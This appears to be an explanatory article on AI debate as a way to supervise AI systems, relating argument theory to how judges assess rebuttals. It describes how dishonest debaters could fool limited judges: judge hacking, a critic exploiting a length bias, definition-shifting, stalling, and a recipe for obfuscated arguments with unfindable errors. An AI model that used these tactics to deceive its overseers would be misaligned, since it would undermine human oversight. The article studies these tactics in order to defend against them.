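# How well arguments in AI debates survive rebuttal, and how judges should read them

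## What is an AI debate, and what does it mean for an argument to survive rebuttal?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge decides which of them is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems whose work people could no longer assess unaided. Much of any debate is rebuttal, in which one debater attacks something the other has said. The target is often a single premise, a statement that supports the conclusion. Refuting one premise defeats some conclusions but barely weakens others, and a judge who cannot tell which has happened may reward the wrong debater.

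### The oversight problem

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good outputs, so someone has to be able to recognise them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and training steers the model toward answers that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when the people scoring cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time.

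Reviewers are already short of time in software, where programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging them into the shared codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company's drive to double its output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, and the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. AI review does not obviously fix this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found no link between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up. A company could in principle handle the volume by hiring more reviewers, but lack of skill is a harder problem. Debate is meant for cases where a reviewer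 reads every line and still cannot see the flaw, so more hours would not help much.

### The game of 2018

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript (the written record of everything the debaters said, in order) and names a winner.
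5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is a poor signal for stopping, because a judge could have felt certain after any of these statements and changed sides after the next.

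A debater who switches arguments loses, so Alice can't save herself by proposing Hawaii at her next turn. This rule is necessary because the full case for an answer is a branching tree of points and counterpoints, too large to show anyone, and a debate follows only one path through it. That path is informative only if each debater has already chosen its best line and must stay on it. Irving and colleagues saw the effect in a small experiment. The debaters knew which handwritten digit an image showed, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that they revealed. The honest debater won 88.9% of games when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar could leave it open.

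In the mathematical argument for the game, the judge is a fast but limited procedure H that takes the question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. If one system supplies an argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) = 1?" If an opponent can then reply with any y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning there is an argument x that the judge accepts whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

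Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large claim. Alice states how many primes lie in a huge range and how many lie in each half of it. If her total is false but the half-counts add up to it, at least one half-count is false too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge tests. A range of about a billion numbers takes about thirty rounds, and the judge does only a little addition and one primality check.

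Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy. The theorem assumes perfect players with unlimited computing power, but real debaters may face a false argument whose wrong step neither of them can find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. In practice, the proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater does best by being honest, and training should push both debaters toward honesty. Whether it is true is an empirical question, and the answer could differ by subject.

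Later versions often give the two players different jobs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model to play both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which assesses the solution. Depending on its instructions, the critic must either confirm solutions that are correct or present the strongest evidence against the solution whether or not it is correct. A weaker model then judges the exchange eight times. If six votes favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

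### Consultancy, the game without an opponent

To find out whether the opponent contributes anything, researchers need a condition without one, so Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge questions the consultant and then decides. The experimenters randomly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge cannot simply trust it. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which a non-expert faces one unreliable expert who is trying to mislead in half the sessions. A milder version is already common. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

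Judges have usually been more accurate under debate than under consultancy, though not in every setting. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because a coin flip decides which side the consultant takes. Debate also differs from consultancy in two ways at once, since the judge sees a case for each answer and an attack on each case. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these effects with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a consultant's speeches for each answer side by side, but neither consultant replies to the other. Any further gain in accuracy under debate measures what refutation contributes.

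### How a dispute narrows

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a debate about something too large to read. A developer wants to train an AI system to write big, complex pull requests. One debater writes the code and the other reviews it.

The reviewing debater claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding debater traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewing debater disputes one step, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program uses), and claims that the library function does not behave as the coding debater says. The coding debater cites the library's documentation. The reviewing debater replies that the production environment, where the code will run, uses a different version of the library from the one documented.

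A person can check this last claim quickly, without understanding the rest of the pull request. If the production version does differ, the coding debater has lost its reason for believing that the library call works, and with it the support for the trace. The function might still return the right value. Under the rules of the game, the debater loses when this reason fails, but how much a judge can infer about the code from the failure depends on how the debater's reasons support one another.

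### Where a rebuttal can strike

An argument has premises, a conclusion, and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. An example is "the documentation says this function returns a sorted list, so it will return a sorted list here". In *Philosophical Reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken (2021) distinguishes three kinds of attack: on the premises, on the conclusion, and on the inference.

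- Undermining disputes a premise: "The documentation does not promise any order."
- Undercutting leaves the premise alone and disputes the inference: "That documentation describes a different version from the one you are running."
- Rebutting, in the narrow sense, supports something incompatible with the conclusion: "I ran it, and the list came back unsorted."

In everyday use, "rebuttal" covers all three. The technical terms also vary in meaning. For example, in *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, "undercut" means an attack on an assumption, which is much closer to undermining.

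The reviewing debater's final move in the pull-request dispute was an undercut. The coding debater had quoted the documentation correctly, but the problem was applying it to production. The same move can be treated as an attack on a premise if the missing assumption ("the documentation describes the production version") is written into the argument. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, discuss this rewriting but prefer to keep attacks on inferences separate, partly because people do reason by steps that usually hold but have exceptions. For someone reading a transcript, the two descriptions are nearly equivalent, provided they remember that the debater may never have written down the premise under attack.

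A deductive inference cannot be undercut, because anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. In Modgil and Prakken's example, John was in Holland Park this morning and Holland Park is in London, so John was in London. If Jan reports having met John in Amsterdam at about that time, his testimony must count against a premise, presumably the one that puts John in the park. But then it turns out that Jan is John's friend, and that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning. This undercuts Jan's testimony, because the usual inference from a witness's statement to its truth fails when the witness has a motive to lie. A rebuttal is itself an argument, so an attack on it can restore the argument it had defeated, as happens here. Even an unanswered attack fails in Modgil and Prakken's framework if the argument under attack is the stronger of the two.

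### Three things that surviving can mean

Suppose the coding debater says a pull request is safe to merge because all the automated tests pass and because a senior engineer read and approved the change. The reviewing debater then shows that the engineer had read only an earlier draft. Whether the argument has survived depends on what one is asking about.

Here the remaining reasons still support the conclusion, though less strongly, because passing tests are some evidence with or without the engineer. Reasons like these, each of which works alone, are called convergent. If the two premises had been linked, so that they worked only together, losing one would have left the conclusion with no support. Whether the judge still votes for the coding debater is a separate question, one of psychology. A judge who trusted the engineer and knows nothing about tests may change sides, while one who never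 cared about the engineer may not notice the loss.

Whether the debater still wins is a separate question. Under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a debater should lose if its opponent exposes a flaw in any one of its arguments, however many it gave. Without this rule, a debater would have to answer every point, and the debate could no longer follow a single path through the tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that judges might find the rule unintuitive and need explicit instruction in it, since a judge who had heard one moving point and one misleading one might be tempted to keep believing the moving one. They also recognized that the rule works poorly when a case combines many weak pieces of evidence. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated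 that confidence.

In that game the judge's vote decides the reward, so the vote differs from what the rules prescribe only when a judge ignores the instructions. Other protocols deliberately separate the vote from the rules. Kenton and colleagues deduct reward from a critic that exceeds its word limit, even if it has persuaded the judge.

These three meanings correspond roughly to a division that Prakken takes from Aristotle. Logical strength is how well the premises support the conclusion, rhetorical strength is how well an argument persuades its audience, and dialectical strength is how well defended it is in a discussion with rules. Prakken uses a small example to show that the last two can conflict. One argument goes straight from p to q, and another goes from p to r and then from r to q. The longer argument is dialectically weaker because it has an extra step for an opponent to attack.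 But it is more persuasive to an audience that accepts each short step and would not accept the direct step from p to q. A debater who spells out its reasoning for the judge therefore gives the opponent more to attack. Prakken doubts that it is wise to merge the three strengths into a single score.

None of the three is the same as the conclusion being true. The tests may all pass while the code fails on an input that no test covers, so good reasons would support a false conclusion. The code could also be fine even if both of the coding debater's reasons don't hold up.

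A verdict can be wrong because of the judge's biases. In early runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and eventually won on almost every problem, because the judge model favoured length. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that human judges rely on prior beliefs and biases that an advanced system could learn to exploit, a failure known as judge hacking. Even when a verdict is correct, the argument behind it may be flawed. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge rules on the generator's final answer, so a solution with a faulty step but the right final number should win.

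A debate protocol can also reject a sound argument by design. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, one debater splits a claim into sub-claims and the other assigns each a probability. The first debater can lose with a correct argument if small changes in those probabilities would overturn its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish correct arguments of this kind from false ones. The first debater needs only one way of splitting the claim that is less sensitive to such changes to win, so a loss may mean that the claim is false or that the debater did not offer such a split.

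## What happens to a conclusion when one of its premises falls?

A premise that falls may have been a conclusion's only support or one of several. Philosophers who study everyday reasoning have terms for this difference, which they developed largely in logic textbooks. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, traces the main distinction to Stephen Thomas, who drew it in 1977 and took some of his vocabulary from Monroe Beardsley's 1950 textbook.

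### Linked, convergent and serial support

Linked premises support a conclusion only when taken together. Hitchcock's example is the argument that there is no life on Mars because the planet's atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium, which life would disturb. The stable atmosphere is no reason to rule out life unless we also know that life would disturb it, and we can't conclude anything about Mars in particular just from knowing that life disturbs atmospheres.

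Convergent reasons each support the conclusion on their own. For example, a case against capital punishment might give three: it violates human rights codes, it can't be reversed if the convict turns out to be innocent, and it isn't needed to stop the convict from repeating the crime. An opponent might show that some murderers kill again in prison. That answers the third reason but leaves the other two as strong as before.

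In a serial argument, each step supports the next. *Walton on Argument Structure* (Goddu, 2007) gives an example in which the temperature has dropped below freezing, so the water on the roads has frozen, so George should not drive home tonight. If the temperature reading came from a broken thermometer, both the claim about ice and the conclusion about driving lose their support, unless someone has seen the ice.

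In Goddu's example, George is also very tired. The ice and the tiredness may be two separate reasons to stay, or George may be able to cope with either one alone and be in danger only when they combine. A reader cannot tell which from the wording of the argument. Goddu prefers to apply "linked" and "convergent" to structures within an argument rather than to the whole, since a long argument can contain both.

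James Freeman, another philosopher in this field, classifies premises by the question each one answers. As *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) summarises his account, a convergent premise answers a request for an additional reason, while a linked premise explains why another premise is relevant. This suits debates because the opponent often asks the question explicitly. In the pull-request dispute, the coding debater cited a library's documentation. If it had added that production runs the documented version, that premise would have been linked to the first, because it explains why the documentation is relevant. If it had instead cited a successful run in production, that would have been an additional reason, and so a convergent premise.

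### Taking a premise away

An obvious way to test whether premises are linked is to take one away and see how much support remains for the conclusion. Douglas Walton collected five versions of this test in a 1996 book. Four of them come from combining two choices. The tester either supposes that the premise is false or suspends it, treating it as neither known to be true nor known to be false. The tester then calls the premises linked either if the rest give no support or if they give too little. In the fifth version, premises are linked if they give much more support together than separately.

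These choices can change whether premises count as linked or convergent. In an example from Freeman, the argument is that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. If the tester suspends the premise about the hair, the wet suit is still some evidence, so the premises are convergent if any remaining support is enough. But if the remaining support has to convince a listener who wants more evidence than a wet suit, the same premises are linked.

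Showing that a premise is false can also do more damage than showing that the debater had no grounds for it. In a dialogue by Yu and Zenker, Tony cites a man's wet hair and wet suit as signs of a recent swim, and Nancy replies that she saw the man's hair and it was dry. Dry hair is evidence against a recent swim, so her reply does more than cancel one of Tony's reasons. If she had said only that Tony was standing too far away to see the hair, he would have lost that reason, but the wet suit would still have counted as much as before. A judge needs to notice which kind of rebuttal a debater has made.

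Walton meant the distinction to help critics work out whether refuting one premise is enough to defeat an argument or whether they must refute them all. *Linked Argumentation* points out that the distinction also matters to the arguer, who can concede one of several convergent reasons and rely on the rest, but can't concede a linked premise without losing the argument.

### Can anyone draw the distinction reliably?

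Goddu (2003) complained that logic textbooks offer "numerous competing and incompatible tests" for whether premises are linked or convergent. Yu and Zenker show that the usual judgments also contradict one another. Most people would call the wet suit and the flattened hair convergent. If convergent means that each premise is sufficient by itself, the wet suit is sufficient. But most people would also call the wet suit linked with the premise that a wet suit implies swimming, which means that the wet suit is not sufficient by itself for the same conclusion.

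Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, adds a simpler difficulty. Someone argues that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install. These look like separate reasons, but both are false, so neither supports the conclusion when the other is removed, and the test classes them as linked. Because the result depends on whether the premises are true, a tester has to evaluate the argument before classifying it, although the classification was supposed to help with the evaluation.

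Yu proposes classifying arguments by counting their argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning such as the appeal to an expert. An argument is linked if it fits one scheme and fits it only once. "Buffett is an expert in investing, and he says Coca-Cola is worth investing in" is a single appeal to an expert, so its premises are linked. The wet suit and the hair are two separate signs, so they are convergent. This count avoids both problems because it does not depend on whether the premises are true. For the same reason, a judge cannot use it to determine how much support survives a rebuttal. Two signs can be convergent in Yu's sense but so weak that losing either one leaves too little to justify the conclusion.

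Scholars also disagree about whether refuting one premise is enough to defeat a linked argument. Freeman's own criterion implies that it is, as Hitchcock observes in *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage* (2015). But Hitchcock's 2014 paper gives a counterexample, which adds to the argument about Mars the false premise that Mars is an asteroid. Refuting that premise makes no difference, because the other two still prove the conclusion. Goddu's counterexample is closer to what a debater might say. Suppose a debater argues that a change isn't ready because it fails its tests on Windows, it fails them on Linux, and a change that fails on either system is not ready. Refuting the claim about Windows leaves a valid argument based on the Linux failure, but refuting the rule about readiness defeats both arguments.

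Some arguments fit neither label. Ten thousand sightings of black ravens support the prediction that the next raven will be black. One mistaken sighting would hardly weaken that support, but several thousand would.

Hitchcock concludes that there may be "no fact of the matter" about whether a given argument is linked or convergent, but he still finds the distinction useful for deciding whether to weigh reasons separately. Goddu is more sceptical and proposes a way to evaluate arguments without it. The evaluator first asks whether the premises, if true, would support the conclusion well enough, supplying unstated premises where the argument needs them. The evaluator then tests each premise, removes any that fail, and asks whether the rest are enough. This method suits debates, where an argument's structure can change from one turn to the next. In Yu and Zenker's dialogue, Tony withdraws the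 claim about the hair. He is left with the wet suit and the premise that swimming makes a suit wet, so an argument that began as convergent has become linked.

A debater who states a bad connecting premise can end up worse off than one who leaves it out, so removing a premise is not always the same as never having stated it. Hitchcock considers an argument that physicians should not deceive their patients about their condition. Its first premise is that everyone would agree that public knowledge of such deception would have worse consequences than public knowledge that physicians may not deceive. Its second is a general rule that deception is unjustified under those conditions. A reader who doubts the rule should find the argument weak, but might find it moderately strong if it had never mentioned the rule. A plausible explanation is that a reader who sees no rule can supply a better one,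 whereas stating the rule commits the arguer to a particular connection between the consequences and the conclusion.

### Chains

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Charles Peirce advised philosophers to trust the "multitude and variety" of their arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. In a passage that Haack quotes in *From the Chain to the Cable*, Peirce said reasoning should form a cable rather than a chain, which is "no stronger than its weakest link". The cable's fibres can be very slender if they are "sufficiently numerous and intimately connected".

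A chain of uncertain steps is usually less likely to hold than its weakest step. Suppose an argument needs twenty steps, each with a probability of 0.95, and the steps are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds doesn't change the probability of any other. The probability that all twenty hold is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Refuting any step reduces this to zero, while proving one beyond doubt raises it only to about 0.38, so an attacker gains far more than a defender from winning one exchange.

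In *Degrees of justification*, the philosopher John Pollock endorses the principle that an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or inference, which would give the twenty-step argument a strength of 0.95. Pollock did not intend his degrees of justification as probabilities, but 0.95 is also the probability that all twenty steps hold if they stand or fall together. If exactly one step is always wrong, though which one varies, the probability that all hold is zero. If a judge knows only that each step has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all twenty hold could be anywhere from zero to 0.95. The figure of 0.36 assumes that the steps are independent.

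Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, objected to multiplication of this kind in *The multiple stage fallacy*. The forecaster Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and given each a probability of 50%, which put Trump's overall chance below 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, his chance was 25% by Silver's estimates but 74% on prediction markets. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that each stage needs a conditional probability, which assumes that Trump has passed the earlier stages. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's guess that Silver was picturing the candidate he had originally expected, without updating for the victories.

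People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 1. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that the market price corresponded to something like 80% for one remaining stage and 90% for the other, figures that would have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them. Anyone who refuses to give a step more than 0.9 must give every ten-step argument a probability of 0.35 or less, however sound it is. In a debate, an attacker could exploit this by dividing one of the opponent's steps into five. If the judge gives each part the 0.95 that the whole step deserved, and multiplies, the step's probability falls to 0.77 although nobody has found a flaw in it.

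None of this makes multiplication a mistake. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and it holds whether or not the steps are independent. Long arguments do accumulate risk, and a judge who has been warned against multiplying may forget that. Dependence can also lower the product. If a plan requires a program to be both very fast and very thorough, success at one may make the other less likely.

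Assuming without grounds that events are independent can do serious harm. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* uses the case of Sally Clark, whose two sons died unexpectedly at about the same age. The police arrested both parents for murder, although no forensic evidence showed that either child had been killed. If some families are more prone than others to sudden infant death, a family that has had one such death is more likely to have another. Multiplying the chance of one death by itself then makes the innocent explanation seem much less likely than it is.

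The product can also mislead because it is the probability that every step of one particular argument holds, and the conclusion may be true for other reasons. Suppose the conclusion would still be true half the time when the twenty-step argument fails somewhere. Its probability is then 0.36 plus half of the remaining 0.64, or 0.68. Someone who lists six necessary conditions and multiplies their probabilities may have overlooked a way for the conclusion to be true without one of them. But the possibility of other routes is not evidence for any of them. If a debater has presented only the twenty steps, the argument supports a probability of only 0.36, and the judge needs other grounds for going higher.

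### Cables

For the opposite case, suppose a reviewing debater claims that a pull request contains a bug and reports three inputs that crash the program. Any one of these reports, if correct, proves the claim. The judge gives each report a probability of 0.6 and again assumes that the reports are independent. The probability that all three are wrong is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, so the probability that at least one is right is 0.936. If the coding debater then refutes one report, that probability falls by about a tenth, to 0.84, whereas refuting one step would have defeated the twenty-step argument.

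Pollock would not add the reasons up, because he denies that two arguments for a conclusion can justify it better than either does alone (the "accrual of reasons"). On his view, three reasons of strength 0.6 together give a conclusion support of only 0.6. An obvious objection is that two independent witnesses are more reliable than one. Hitchcock reports Pollock's reply that the two testimonies are premises of a single argument, whose strength has to be assessed as a whole. This narrows the disagreement, since both sides accept that the second witness helps. An advantage of Pollock's approach is that a judge has to consider what the testimonies show together, including whether the witnesses compared notes, before giving the second one any credit.

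Hitchcock contrasts this with a formula from Marcin Selinger, who does let independent arguments accumulate. If two arguments separately make a conclusion acceptable to degrees x and y, both above one half, together they give

x ⊕ y = 2x + 2y − 2xy − 1.

Two arguments worth 0.75 each give 0.875, and three worth 0.6 each give 0.744. The second result is lower than 0.936 because 0.6 means something different here. On Selinger's scale 0.5 is neutral, so an argument worth 0.6 is only slightly better than none, whereas in the crash example 0.6 is the chance of having an actual proof. Hitchcock sees the dispute between Pollock and Selinger as an unresolved conflict of intuitions. But most reasons in a debate are evidence that falls short of proof, and a judge who combines them as if each were sufficient will overrate the case.

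### Reasons that share a premise

The figure of 0.936 also disappears if the reports have something in common. Suppose the reviewing debater produced all three crashes on its own machine, using a particular version of a library. The crashes matter only if production uses that version too, and the judge gives this a probability of 0.75. Each report also has a separate part, namely that the crash comes from the new code and not from the way the debater set up the test. The judge gives each separate part a probability of 0.8. If all these parts are independent of one another, each report is still worth 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, exactly as before. Together, however, the reports are worth

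0.75 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.744.

The total can never rise above 0.75, however many crashes the debater adds, because they all depend on the library version. If production uses a different version, all three reports fail at once.

The remaining support now depends on why a premise failed. If the coding debater shows that one crash came from a badly written test, the other two reports still give support of 0.72. If it shows that production uses a different library version, they give no support. The judge may also learn that the crash does not happen in production, but not why. A wrong library version is then more likely, and the remaining support drops to 0.36.

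| How three reasons worth 0.6 each combine | All three stand | One fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strongest counts (Pollock) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Selinger's formula | 0.744 | 0.68 |
| Each is sufficient, and they are independent | 0.936 | 0.84 |
| Each is sufficient, but they share a premise | 0.744 | 0.72 if its separate part was wrong; 0.36 if the cause is unknown; 0 if the shared premise was wrong |

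(That 0.744 appears twice is a coincidence.)

A debater can also make one reason look like several. The program may crash on an empty list, on a list whose only item the user has deleted, and on a file with no entries. If all three crashes come from the same fault in the handling of empty lists, there is one report with a probability of 0.6, and a judge who counts three will arrive at 0.936. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this kind of inflation as the reverse of Yudkowsky's complaint. Adding alternative routes can make almost anything look likely, just as adding stages that must all succeed can make almost anything look unlikely, even when the individual probabilities seem moderate and reasonable. A judge can guard against this by asking what single discovery would defeat several of the reasons at once.

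### What a refutation leaves behind

When a premise falls, the judge should assess the conclusion using whatever else they know about it. Suppose the coding debater refutes all three crash reports. The pull request could still contain a bug, and if a third of similar pull requests do, the judge should start again from a probability of about one third. The judge might reasonably go lower, because a capable reviewer searching hard and finding only false alarms is some evidence that there are no bugs. But that is a separate inference, and its strength depends on how well the reviewer searched.

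A false premise may also change what the judge thinks of the debater. *Effects of a Proven Error on Evaluations of Witness Testimony*, by Lavis and Brewer, reports two experiments in which observers learned that a witness had got one detail wrong. The error affected how reliable they found the other parts of the testimony and the testimony as a whole. Under a California jury instruction from *People v. Riel* (2000), reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, jurors were to distrust the rest of a witness's testimony if the witness had deliberately lied about something important. They could reject all of it unless the evidence as a whole made the other parts probable.

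The instruction covers deliberate lies but not honest mistakes, which is sensible because everyone gets details wrong. Distrust after a lie follows the same logic as the shared library version. Every claim that a judge accepts on a debater's word depends on the premise that the debater is trustworthy, so one lie can undermine claims that seem unrelated. It doesn't weaken a claim that the judge can check directly, such as which version of the library production uses.

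## Can a false argument survive because nobody can find the faulty premise?

In the examples so far, a debater who attacked an argument knew which premise to attack. But when researchers at the AI company OpenAI ran debates between people in 2019 and 2020, they found that an honest debater can know an argument is false and still be unable to say where it goes wrong.

### Physics debates between people

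Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first half-year of this work in *Writeup*. Two people who understood a physics question stood in for the AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one, while a judge who knew less physics tried to tell who was right. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that confuse most people but need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight.) The team avoided questions that even the debaters could not explain. They had trouble with one about slinkies, because videos clearly show what happens but nobody could say why.

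The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when bright, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team then stopped gathering large numbers of verdicts and instead looked for dishonest tricks that worked, changed the rules to block them, and tried again. This found weaknesses quickly, but it produced examples rather than success rates.

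The simplest trick was to avoid the question. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. To stop this, the team gave the debate a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the final round, which should concern something very narrow, wins the debate.

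Under this structure, a debater can still frame the problem misleadingly, so that every claim is true but together they point to the wrong answer. The honest debater then has no false claim to attack. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a rule for this case. Each round also includes the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round, and the honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round. In effect, the rule lets a debater challenge an inference even when all its premises are true.

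A debater could also stall by repeatedly returning to the same point. Under the revised rules, a debater loses a small part of its score each time it chooses the subject of the next round. A debater who knows of a real error can accept several of these losses, because it will recover the points when it reaches the error. One who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding an error. The rule relies on the debaters knowing where the mistake is. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that the judge can't choose the subject well, because a non-expert listening to two physicists would only be guessing.

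The debates also needed a rule for scoring probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater will look more accurate whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. To correct for this, Barnes and Christiano used a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 on its opponent when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so it does worse on average.

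### Cross-examination

Shifting definitions were harder to deal with. In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement need not, because the air was also pushing water aside. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make water spill, but there is no increase. No single meaning makes both steps true, but a debater can defend whichever step is under attack by switching to the meaning that makes it true, and a judge concentrating on one narrow round may not notice the switch.

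Cross-examination forces the debater to choose a meaning in advance.

1. The organisers save a copy of the debater as it was just after it wrote the sentence.
2. Outside the main debate, the opponent asks this copy whether "displacement" includes the air below the waterline or only the ice.
3. The copy has not seen the later rounds, so it does not know which half of the argument is under attack and cannot choose the convenient meaning.
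4. If the copy says "only the ice", the opponent attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling. If it says "ice and air", the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases.
5. If the copy's answers vary when the opponent repeats the question, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

Saving a copy of a language model is easy, since the organisers only need to remove the later messages from the text it reads. With people, the team had to improvise, so if an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters could replay the debate from the earlier round. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds could answer. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical cases. In theory, with perfect players, it also extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially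 long, provided each step is easy to check.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

Cross-examination works against a debater who keeps an argument vague, but not against one who commits to a precise argument with an error that neither side can find. Barnes came across such a case while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets had to go equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could argue that one jet would go farther by citing Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

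Barnes and Christiano later called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps in the argument are bad. A few bad steps are enough to make the argument fail, and there are too many steps to search for them. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplified example concerns RSA-2048, a huge product of two primes. The honest debater shows that it is not prime by running a test and proving that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, and splits this into the claims that it has none below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one of these must be false, but the dishonest debater has chosen X so that each seems equally likely to be the false one. An opponent who could reliably tell which was false, for any X, could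 find the factors. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint in return, saying that the proof of the test's reliability contains an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. A judge can probably see that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors, so a failure to find an error in the proof is good evidence that there isn't one. They worry more about arguments that look ordinary, and they describe how a dishonest debater could make one. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The sub-claim must also support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends each sub-claim in the same way, until it is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims, all of which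 it is allowed to assume, to make the false answer easy to defend.

Formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. Let F be false and let A be a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater supports F with two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split each claim again with a new uncertain statement, which gives four claims. Exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Seven rounds of splitting produce 128 claims, 127 of them true.

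### One false step in a hundred

Suppose a dishonest debater's argument has 100 linked steps, exactly one of which is false. All the steps look equally plausible, and settling whether a step is true takes so much work that the debate can cover only one. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but only from experience that it cannot explain to the judge, so it has to choose a step at random. On average, it picks the false step in one debate out of 100. In the other 99, the judge examines a true step and sides with the dishonest debater.

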